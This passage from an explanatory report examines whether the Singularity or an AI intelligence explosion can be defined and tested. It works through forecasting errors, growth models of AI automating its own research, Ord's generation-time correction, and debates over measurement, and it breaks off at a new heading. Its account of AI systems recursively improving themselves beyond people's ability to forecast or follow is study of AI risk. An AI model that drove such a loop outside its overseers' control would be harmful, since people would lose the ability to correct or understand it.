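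A test of this would compare forecasts made a fixed time ahead, such as one year, because forecasts made further ahead normally have larger errors. It would also measure errors as ratios, because a constant 20% error in an exponentially growing quantity gets larger every year in absolute terms. If Vinge is right, one-year errors measured this way will grow once AI systems take over the research, and will grow less in fields where people still do the work.

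The direction of the errors matters too. If forecasters always guess too low, they may just need a steeper curve, which would be evidence for Kurzweil's or Good's version of the Singularity. Vinge's version needs errors that stay large after forecasters try steeper curves. Errors in both directions would be good evidence for it, and so would important developments that nobody had thought to forecast.

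Poor measurement could produce a similar pattern. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought AI systems might plausibly handle 100-hour tasks by the end of 2026, up from about 12 hours that spring. METR's tasks only go up to about 16 hours, so they could not confirm such a forecast even if the trend continued that far.

A scoring rule can show whether widening the error bars was worthwhile. A standard rule for 90% intervals adds the width of the interval to 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and lower scores are better. Take the two ranges from the earlier example, 6 to 12 and 1 to 900, and measure distances in powers of ten. If the outcome falls inside both, the narrow range scores about 0.3 and the wide one about 3. If the outcome is ten times the top of the narrow range, the narrow range scores about 20 and the wide one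 still scores about 3. The wide range is therefore the better choice if misses of that size happen more than about 13% of the time. By this standard, Vinge's idea could improve forecasts without supplying a curve, provided that forecasters widened their ranges at the right moment.

The point where forecasting stops is hard to date, because machines do not become cleverer than people on a single day. Deep Blue beat the best human chess player in 1997, and AI forecasting continued as before. Many forecasters now focus more on the automation of AI research, which is easier to recognise and more likely to disrupt the trends they rely on.

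### Forecasters who stop at automated research

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues. The group has run more than 30 sessions of a role-playing exercise based on it. Each session starts in the scenario's April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman programmer and begun to speed up its own research. The group chose that moment because it is the last one that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

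Kokotajlo had also stopped short in 2021. He intended to continue that year's scenario through human-level AI and beyond, but he published it only up to 2026. His stopping point was about five years ahead in 2021 but only two years ahead by 2025. One would expect this if forecasting stops at a roughly fixed date rather than at a fixed distance from the present. This is only one forecaster, however, and he did not define the two stopping points in the same way.

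The evaluators at METR (2025) used conditional forecasts to look beyond a similar point. They considered what might follow if AI progress became three times as fast, which could mean that AI was transforming research productivity. They were "very uncertain" where this would lead, so they chose a few broad indicators, including the risk of COVID-scale disasters and unprecedented changes in global energy consumption. They allowed for energy use to rise or fall, so they were unsure even of the direction.

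None of this shows that Vinge's explanation is right. Forecasts may get worse after the automation of research because there are no past cases to learn from, or because governments and companies could respond in many ways. Errors also accumulate in a long scenario, because each step depends on the ones before it. These problems would arise even if AI systems were no smarter than people.

Kokotajlo's group also forecasts past the threshold. AI Futures (2025) models when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become much better than the best humans at almost every mental task. The model puts the automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. A change of several years in the date of the threshold gives reason to doubt precise forecasts of what comes after it.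 But the group still estimates how much AI will speed up research, including after machines have taken over the work.

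## The case that it is a feedback loop whose strength can be measured

To estimate how much AI will speed up research, forecasters need a model of AI systems improving AI. Most such models are mathematical versions of Good's intelligence explosion. The outcome in these models depends largely on one number, the strength of the feedback loop, which researchers can try to estimate before any explosion begins.

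Prominent AI researchers support this version of the Singularity. In September 2026, Alan Chan and 21 co-authors argued in a working paper that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that the co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) summarises the argument in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Only thousands of people do research on the most advanced AI systems, but companies can run many copies of an AI system at once, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. Those would help build better systems, which would increase the effective workforce again.

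### Computers that design faster computers

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, modelled such a loop four decades ago. In Ord's illustration of the idea, computer speed first doubles in two years, and the researchers responsible are programs running on those computers. After each doubling they work twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

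The original model is more gradual. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, began with human computer scientists and added machines as money allowed. Let c be the size of the research community, with the human one counted as 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as spending, R, can buy machines for it. In the second, the percentage growth of computing power per dollar, x, is proportional to the size of the community, c. Solomonoff chose the constant a so that people alone would double x every four years. Once the machines match the human community, c is 2 and the doubling time is two years.

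Combining the equations gives dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because c is squared, it becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive level of spending, R, which affects only the date. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, this happens in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half.

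Solomonoff thought that hardware equal to 10,000 human brains might cost $100 million by about 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" in 11 years, if the software was ready. He considered infinity "a bit high" and expected at least a hundredfold increase instead. He took the infinity as a sign that his equations would stop being valid, and he was least confident in his assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially.

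*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models people and computers as adding to the same stock of knowledge. Each addition multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. People add knowledge at a steady rate, and computers add it in proportion to their speed. At first computers add little, and speed grows much as it does under Moore's law. If people's contributions alone would double speed every two years, then adding the computers' contributions puts speed only about 5% above that exponential nine years before the asymptote.

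Moravec soon decided that the link between knowledge and speed was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He then tried weaker links. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) shows that the asymptote becomes more remote, but never disappears, as the exponent in the growth equation falls towards 1. If growth starts at 10% a year, an exponent of 1.5 puts the asymptote 20 years away, as in the earlier table. An exponent of 1.1 puts it 100 years away, and 1.01 puts it 1,000 years away. A forecaster therefore needs to know how far the exponent is above 1, because growth with an exponent only just above 1 would look exponential for centuries.

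Readers on a mailing list were sceptical of Moravec's equations. In *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objects that knowledge is unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and ever more computers and people would be harder to coordinate. The reply to Finney describes a more serious problem, that such exercises "try to reinvent fifty years of economic research" on growth.

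### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists did have an equation that allowed for both of Finney's effects. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and without its constant it is

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If λ is 0.5, adding 1% more researchers speeds up progress by about 0.5%, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same absolute amount to A each year, so the percentage growth rate halves every time A doubles.

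Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ/A^β. For that rate to stay constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research labour then produces λ/β doublings of technology. The fraction λ/β is the returns ratio, which researchers call r. From here on, r means this ratio, not the exponent in the earlier simple growth equation. If r is ½, the number of researchers has to quadruple for each doubling of technology. The model can therefore explain why economic growth was roughly steady over the twentieth century even though the number of researchers grew exponentially.

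Now suppose that AI systems supply all the labour. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that a doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and L^λ can be replaced by A^λ:

dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β)

Growth is singular if the exponent is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β, so that the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Doubling the software doubles the workforce. If r is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next doubling, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is below 1, it takes longer. When growth is singular, the difference λ − β affects how soon the asymptote comes.

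In this model, A is the number of AI researchers the chips can run, and those researchers never become more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He thinks it may be a lower bound on what could happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Sixteen months to infinity

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work through an example with Chan and colleagues' central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The returns ratio is 1.39. The exponent on A is also 1.39, but only because β is so close to 1. In the example, software efficiency initially grows by about 15.4% a month with continuous compounding, which would double it every 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant. The time to the asymptote is 1 divided by (0.39 × 0.154), or about 16.7 months.

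| Months elapsed | Software efficiency | Doubling time at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.5 months |
| 6 | 3.1 | 2.9 months |
| 12 | 26 | 5.5 weeks |
| 15 | 380 | 2 weeks |
| 16 | 4,100 | 5 days |
| 16.5 | 190,000 | 29 hours |
| 16.7 | no finite value | none |

After 15 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at the original rate would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues get a similar figure, about a year and a half, according to Dong Jing (2026) on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

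The date depends heavily on the inputs. The first doubling takes 3.9 months because progress accelerates along the way. If it took 4.5 months, the asymptote would move to 19 months. Lowering λ from 1.40 to 1.20 would instead put it at 34 months. In Jones's model, λ is normally at or below 1, whereas a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. The estimates of λ and β depend on each other, so a lower λ might come with a lower β, but λ above 1 is a strong assumption and the explosion in this example depends on it.

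To account for luck as well, Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate discoveries that arrive at random, but more often as software improves. If each discovery improves software by 1%, the explosion comes after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each one doubles software efficiency, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. As the explosion approaches, the remaining time stays equally uncertain in percentage terms. They suggest that anyone planning around such a model should watch the current doubling time rather than a calendar date.

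Chan and colleagues interpret "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where the model breaks down, and the last rows of the table show why. By month 16.5, the AI researchers would have to double the efficiency of their own software in little more than a day. In that time they would have to devise, test and implement the improvements, although training a leading model can take months. The equation has no term for these delays. It also puts no limit on efficiency, so it allows a fixed stock of chips to do an unlimited amount of useful cognitive work. The model might describe the first year well and still be badly wrong about the seventeenth month.

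People could also weaken the loop deliberately. Li and colleagues calculate that moving a fixed share of the AI workforce to other work, such as safety research, would only delay the asymptote, but that moving a rising share could remove it. With these values of λ and β, growth becomes exponential if the share reaches 47% when software is ten times as efficient as at the start, then 85% when it is a thousand times as efficient.

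### Whether software alone could explode

The example holds the number of chips constant, which matters because many sceptics expect hardware to limit any intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote Chan's paper, addressed that objection in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research but nobody added computing power. Software here includes a model's design, its training methods and data, and the tools built around it. If progress kept speeding up under these conditions, the acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning it would need no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips.

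Eth and Davidson start with the size of the AI workforce. Training an AI system takes far more computation than running one copy of it. They estimated that the computers used to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected this to reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to replace researchers might be very inefficient. If a system needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expected later improvements in efficiency to solve this problem. They estimated that software efficiency was already doubling about every six months, and that the extra researchers might cut that to a month or two.

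A larger workforce speeds up progress once. To show when progress would keep accelerating, Eth and Davidson imagine one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

- If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the researchers must write 2, 6 and then 18. The doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out.
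- If each doubling needs twice as many papers, every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.
- If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, then a little over a month. The series adds up to eight months, when the model reaches infinity.

The returns ratio, r, is about 0.6 in the first case, 1 in the second and 1.7 in the third. Progress could still be dramatic even if it eventually fizzled. If the first doubling of software took a month and r was 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in under a year before slowing down. If r was 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

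The strongest objection to the argument is that research needs experiments, and experiments need computing power. Past improvements in software came while researchers had more and more of it. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need, and that researchers can learn a lot from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. A huge AI workforce could also design experiments more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early. But Eth and Davidson think fixed hardware might make ideas run out faster, because each past increase in computing power gave researchers new easy discoveries. After allowing for fixed hardware, their best guess for r was 0.5 to 2, which leaves the outcome uncertain.

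Training time could be another obstacle. If each new system takes months to train, each cycle of the loop must take at least that long. Eth and Davidson propose that AI companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and still allow a tenfold increase in the model's effective size. If each run were somewhat shorter than the last, training times might eventually approach zero. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

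Loops outside software might also matter. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* considers loops in which AI improves chip technology and chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another, along with an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these links together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single sector does so alone. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it means that a software returns ratio below 1 would not by itself rule out explosive growth.

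### Ord's correction

All these equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice it comes in rounds, since an AI system has to help build its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. Audio feedback also comes in rounds. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to complete the loop, and the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are usually too short to notice, so a smooth curve describes them well enough. Rounds of AI development can take months, so treating them as instantaneous changes the result.

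If every round of improvement takes three months, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite time. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the improvements are. For example, suppose each round adds the square of current capability. The continuous version of this rule gives a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite time, but fixed rounds give only a double exponential, the shape Kurzweil preferred.

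Ord's theorem covers rounds of varying length. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the improvements. Growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds.
2. The improvements add up to more than any finite limit.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. It is surprisingly strict, because the generation time can shrink towards zero without meeting it. If the rounds take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the first million take about 14 years, and the total keeps rising without limit. Halving the generation time each round easily meets the condition, which is why Ord's retelling of Solomonoff's model still reaches infinity after four years.

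The second condition is much easier to meet, because adding the same amount every time is enough. Even very large improvements cannot compensate for rounds that shorten too slowly. An asymptote therefore depends almost entirely on the shrinking generation time, yet the standard model does not include it.

Li and colleagues reached a consistent result by adding a delay to their equation, so that an improvement enlarges the workforce only after deployment. Any fixed delay removes the asymptote, whatever the value of r, but growth can still be very fast. With a three-month delay and the same estimates as before, the logarithm of software efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that stage, software that was a thousand times as efficient as at the start would be a million times as efficient about six months later, and a trillion times as efficient about six months after that.

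Defenders of the singular model might answer that some rounds are very short, since an AI system can rewrite the tools around it in seconds. Li and colleagues say their result does not cover a system with an additional, instant loop. Ord agrees that loops range from seconds for such tools to decades for a new way of making chips. But the fastest ones improve only a small part of the system, and he expects their gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. That is plausible, though nobody knows how much AI systems could improve between training runs. Ord also accepts that training times could shrink as Eth and Davidson propose, but he expects them to reach a minimum well above zero.

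### Fast growth without an asymptote

The correction affects how a forecaster should interpret accelerating growth. In Ord's example of monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, someone using the standard model would wrongly conclude that growth was hyperbolic. The measure would still increase about 310-fold in the first year if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month.

A rough way to tell the two patterns apart is to track 1 divided by the growth rate, which in hyperbolic growth falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the asymptote. Rates of 10% and 20% give values of 10 and 5, so a hyperbola would reach infinity about a month later. A third rate of 30% gives 3.3, so the fall is already slowing. Even a perfect fit would not show that growth will stay hyperbolic, because whether a curve has an asymptote depends on everything it does later. Ord therefore regards evidence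 that r is above 1 today as limited support for an explosion. He would also want to know how r has been changing, and how far and how quickly the generation time can fall.

He expects an intelligence explosion, if there is one, to pass through several phases. At first people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Eventually the rounds cannot get any shorter. If each still improves the system by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally the improvements themselves shrink as the system approaches some ceiling, and the curve flattens into an S-shape. The ceiling could come from a shortage of suitable training data, or from the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, so it may be lower than the greatest intelligence possible.

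An invented example shows where the singular model would fail. Suppose the first round takes six months, each later round is 10% shorter, and every round improves the system by 50%. If this continued indefinitely, the rounds would add up to 60 months, putting the asymptote five years away. Now suppose no round can take less than a month. The two versions match for the first 50 months, during which the system improves about a thousandfold. After 59 months, the singular model gives an improvement of 4.9 million times, but with the one-month minimum it is 38,000 times. From month 50 onward, the system with the minimum improves about 130-fold a year, compared with a little over twofold at the start.

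A forecaster using the singular model would have done very well for four years and then been wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. To know when to stop trusting it, they would need an estimate of the shortest possible round. Ord suggests that AI companies should have to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the later stage where models learn by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. He adds that AI research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve. For example, if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

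## The case that the idea is too ill-defined to test

The models of the feedback loop give exact answers only after someone decides what A measures and what would count as an explosion. Critics doubt that anyone can settle these questions well enough to test the idea of a Singularity. Some of their complaints are about the word, which a forecaster can stop using, but their complaints about measurement would remain whatever the event was called.

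### A word with many meanings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) that different authors used the word "Singularity" to mean different things, and that sometimes a single author did so on different occasions. *The Singularity is Nonsense* reproduces his list of three meanings: extremely fast technological development, the creation of superhuman AI, and a point beyond which we can predict almost nothing. Vinge seemed to believe in all three. But suppose that superhuman AI arrived and technology advanced extremely fast, yet people could still predict a good deal. We could say either that there was no Singularity or that there was one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom called this a "purely verbal question", which means that no observation could answer it.

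He particularly disliked making unpredictability part of the definition. If nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody could tell what their actions would lead to, so they would have no reason to try to bring about a good outcome.

One meaning of "Singularity" is close to the opposite of the others. In the same collection, the writer Damien Broderick describes how the futurist Anders Sandberg sorted the meanings into three types, one of which was the inflection point of a giant S-curve, where progress begins to slow. Both accelerating progress and the end of that acceleration could therefore be taken as signs of the Singularity. Fisher and Severini, citing later work by Sandberg, count nine overlapping conceptions.

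Economists have tried to define the Singularity with numbers, but they chose different ones. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions published since 1965 and found that most terms never caught on beyond the people who coined them. William Nordhaus defined the Singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. Tom Davidson set the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30%. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described two kinds of growth explosion, one in which growth rates rise without limit and one in which output becomes infinite. If the world economy grew by a steady 25% a year for a decade, that would meet Nordhaus's definition but none of the others.

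Even specialists who define their terms carefully can give the same term two meanings. Eth and Davidson used the acronym ASARA for AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. In another paper from the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used it for AI that could replace each researcher with 30 systems thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which is 900 times as much labour per researcher.

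"Recursive self-improvement" also has no agreed definition. Two researchers at METR reported in a short note that some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from AI systems to the development of better ones. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it for AI that can develop its own successor without people, and wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened yet. By the broadest definition, recursive self-improvement began some time ago. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about how AI companies work and still disagree about whether it was under way.

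Pressed further, this complaint leaves believers in the Singularity with three unattractive options.

- They can take the word literally, as a quantity becoming infinite. Infinities turn up in equations but probably never in nature, so nobody will ever observe a Singularity.
- They can take it as a metaphor for the enormous change that continued exponential progress would bring. But the data so far fit an S-curve about as well, so they don't favour the Singularity over its main rival.
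- They can say it is neither, in which case the claim has no clear content and nothing could show it to be false.

A model with a literal singularity can still be useful. In a simple model of water circling a drain, halving the distance to the centre doubles the water's speed, so the speed at the centre is infinite. No one expects to see that, but the model can still be accurate a few centimetres away. The metaphorical reading can also be tested, because an exponential and an S-curve that agree today give different values later, and forecasters can be scored on those values. The idea is untestable only if the term is left undefined, and believers can avoid that by supplying a definition.

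### A condition in place of the word

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers several definitions. AI research is automatable when AI systems can make improvements at least as good as people's, at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs. An intelligence explosion requires capabilities to become infinite in a finite time. Automation need not lead to self-sustaining acceleration, and such acceleration need not lead to an explosion, although I. J. Good assumed that automation would "unquestionably" lead to one.

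Their test for self-sustaining acceleration uses elasticities. A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency changes the speed of further improvement by two routes. The first is direct: past discoveries may make the next ones easier or harder. The second is through the AI systems, which become more capable and so contribute more to research. The strength of each route is the product of the elasticities along it. If the two strengths add up to more than 1, efficiency grows at a rising percentage rate.

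For example, suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency directly speeds up further improvement by 0.3%. The gain also makes AI systems 0.8% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.5%. The total is 0.3 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.7, so growth slows down. If AI systems became twice as useful in research, the total would be 0.3 + (0.8 × 1.0) = 1.1, and growth would speed up. In the earlier model of fully automated research, the direct route has strength 1 − β and the route through AI labour has strength λ, so the total is above 1 exactly when the returns ratio, r, is above 1.

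Evidence could count against this claim, and researchers can estimate its parts separately. But it covers much less than the Singularity does, since a total of 1.1 would not show that people will merge with their machines, as Kurzweil expects, or that forecasting will fail, as Vinge expected. The METR researchers, who helped write the paper, decided not to use even "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. The critics are surely right about the vocabulary, but the hypothesis can be tested without it.

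### Intelligence has no agreed scale

Testing the hypothesis still requires a quantity to measure, and Ord finds two difficulties with using intelligence. The familiar one is that people disagree about what it is. Most benchmarks measure what a system can do, but the AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently. On his view, if two systems play a game equally well, the one that needed a thousandth of the practice is more intelligent. Researchers would also have to decide how much weight to give each ability. There is also no single human level for machines to pass. *The Singularity is Nonsense* points out that people's scores on intelligence tests vary widely, and that machines far exceed us at some tasks while lagging at others.

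The less familiar difficulty is that a ranking of AI systems, even one everyone agreed on, doesn't measure how far apart the systems are. Ord's example is chess, where Elo ratings are logarithmic and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 Elo points a year, its rating rises linearly but its odds of winning rise exponentially. Ignoring draws, the odds go from even to about 1.8 to 1 after one year, 3.2 to 1 after two, 5.6 to 1 after three and 10 to 1 after four. Both descriptions are correct, but Ord complains that papers have contrasted "linear" progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere, when the contrast may come from the units.

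The choice of scale can determine whether returns seem to be rising or falling. Suppose a measure of AI grows as the tenth power of time, so that it is 1 after one year, 1,024 after two and 59,049 after three. The second yearly gain is much larger than the first. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same values are 0, 3.0 and 4.8, and the second gain is smaller than the first. Forecasters using different scales could therefore disagree about whether progress in the same systems is speeding up or slowing down.

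Whether growth is super-exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. In Ord's earlier example, the monthly growth rate rises by ten percentage points each month, reaching 100% at month 10 and 200% at month 20, with continuous compounding. The logarithm of the same measure grows by 20% a month at month 10 but only 10% at month 20, so its growth isn't super-exponential.

Whether growth is singular depends less on the choice of measure, because a curve with a vertical asymptote still has one after taking logarithms. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. People who disagree about which of two similar measures to use can still agree about whether growth is singular.

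This is a good reply in principle, but it may not help a forecaster much in practice. In the singular column of this report's first table, the quantity reaches 100 in year 18 and becomes infinite in year 20. Its base-10 logarithm also becomes infinite in year 20, but it is 2 in year 18 and still only 8.6 about nine hours before the end.

The elasticity test offers a better reply, because the scale for capability cancels out of it. If researchers squared their capability score, a 1% rise in efficiency would raise the score by twice as large a percentage. But each 1% rise in the score would speed up research by half as much, so the product would stay the same. The test then depends on algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural unit in computation. Whether *capabilities* are accelerating still depends on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues add that efficiency could accelerate while capabilities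 did not, for instance if there were a hard limit on what AI models could do.

### An infinite score without infinite ability

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. One is the average time between failures, which engineers often use to rate machines. The table shows a hypothetical AI system whose chance of making a fatal mistake falls by one percentage point a year.

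| Year | Chance of failure in each hour of work | Average time between failures | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 25 hours | 17 hours |
| 1 | 3% | 33 hours | 23 hours |
| 2 | 2% | 50 hours | 34 hours |
| 3 | 1% | 100 hours | 69 hours |
| 4 | 0% | no finite value | no finite value |

The average time between failures follows a hyperbola with an asymptote in year 4, even though reliability has only risen in a straight line from 96% to 100%. Perfect reliability may be hard to achieve, but it isn't paradoxical.

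Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe such cases. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates and that a different choice removed it. The infinity at the centre remained in any coordinates. An infinite time between failures is removable, because it disappears when we plot the percentage of successes instead.

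The last column of the table is a time horizon of the sort METR measures, which could reach infinity in much the same way. Ord notes that a system with an infinite horizon might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas, while another system might solve much harder problems or use much less computation. Ord also doubts that a rising horizon would shorten the generation time much, because the horizon measures how long a system can keep going, not how fast it works.

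In the table, a steady fall in the error rate produced hyperbolic growth without any feedback, so a hyperbolic trend in time horizons would be weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. It is sensible to plot the failure rate as well, and to doubt that feedback caused the trend if that rate is simply heading for zero.

Efficiency has a natural unit, but it has a similar weakness. Unlimited computation would solve many problems, but Ord is not sure it would solve those where nobody can automatically check the quality of an answer. Much recent progress has come from letting models practise on tasks with checkable answers. If efficiency became infinite, the date might only mark when AI had effectively solved problems of that kind.

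### Whether any finite record could settle it

Even if everyone agreed on a measure, Ord argues, observations over a limited range could neither confirm nor rule out singular growth unless the forecaster makes strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on everything it does later, so growth that looks too slow to produce one could speed up, and growth that looks fast enough could slow down.

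Growth that reaches an asymptote can at first look almost the same as growth that never does, as two invented histories show. In the first, a measure of AI doubles five times, in 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. Each doubling takes 12 months divided by its place in the sequence. If this continues, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. In the second, the divisor is the place in the sequence raised to the power 1.1, so the doublings take 12, 5.6, 3.6, 2.6 and 2.0 months. That total is finite, and the asymptote arrives after about ten and a half years. After five doublings, the two histories are less than two months apart, and real measurements of AI are too rough to separate them reliably.

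Ord's argument is sound, but it is mostly a problem for claims that an asymptote exists, which a forecaster doesn't need to make. The argument applies equally to exponential growth, since no record can show that a quantity will keep doubling forever. People still use exponentials to forecast the next few years, and they can use a singular curve in the same way without knowing whether it reaches infinity. Cunningham and colleagues accept that elasticities may change, so acceleration that sustains itself today might not do so later, but they think even a temporary period of it would be notable.

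### How many improvements an observer would need

A more practical problem is whether an observer could recognise accelerating growth before it was nearly over. Li and colleagues worked this out for a deliberately easy case. In their model, improvements to AI software arrive at random, either at a constant average rate, which gives steady exponential growth, or at a rate that rises by the same percentage with each improvement, which leads to an explosion. The observer records the waiting times between improvements, then decides once which of the two is happening, and must have no more than a 5% chance of being wrong in either case.

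Each improvement multiplies software efficiency by 1 + h. In the accelerating case, the arrival rate is proportional to efficiency raised to the power ε, so every improvement adds ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h) to the logarithm of the rate. When ℓ is small, the number of improvements needed is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z is 1.645, the standard statistical value for a 5% error. The estimates by Chan and colleagues give an ε of 0.39. If each improvement raises efficiency by 10%, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953, or about 0.037, and the formula gives 3.19 × 8.98, or about 29 improvements. The exact calculation by Li and colleagues gives 30. After 30 improvements, efficiency has risen about 17-fold, and the average time between improvements has fallen from 19 days to six.

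The powers of a third arise because later observations are much more informative. The first few waiting times are almost the same under either hypothesis, but by the thirtieth the expected wait differs threefold. The evidence therefore grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements. Weak acceleration still takes many observations to detect. If ε were 0.039 instead of 0.39, the observer would need about 133 improvements of 10%, by which time efficiency would have risen some 300,000-fold.

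The size of the improvements matters even more to someone who hopes for a warning. The table uses an ε of 0.39 and the same starting growth rate as before.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Rise in efficiency by then | Average months before the decision | Average months left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 |
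| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer can tell what is happening with most of the time remaining if progress consists of many small steps, but only about a week before the end if it comes in tenfold leaps.

Real observers would do worse than this. Li and colleagues assume that the observer knows the starting rate and exactly how much each improvement would speed things up. They suspect, but have not proved, that an observer who didn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the size of the speed-up were unknown, no fixed number of improvements would be enough, because the acceleration could always be too slight to detect. Repeating the test after every improvement would also produce more false alarms.

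In practice, observers may not know what to count. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, in 372 groups of related results, and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Someone counting each new idea as one event could have arrived at 722, 719 or 372. Improvements to AI software are no easier to count, and companies keep many of them secret.

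An observer who cannot count improvements could wait to see whether an explosion happens, but this test is slow if the strength of the loop, r, is uncertain. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution that gives r a 90% chance of being between about 0.73 and 2.09, and a 74% chance of being above 1. Even if r is above 1, there is a 15% chance that the asymptote is more than five years away and a 7% chance that it is more than ten. The average wait in that case is infinite, because r may be only just above 1.

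The hypothesis can still lose support gradually, as most hypotheses do. On these figures, five years without an explosion would lower the probability that r is above 1 from 74% to about 30%, and ten years would lower it to about 18%. But those years count only from when AI systems do all the research. If no explosion comes, believers can say that this stage hasn't started yet, unless they have committed beforehand to a sign that it has.

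### A story with a fixed ending

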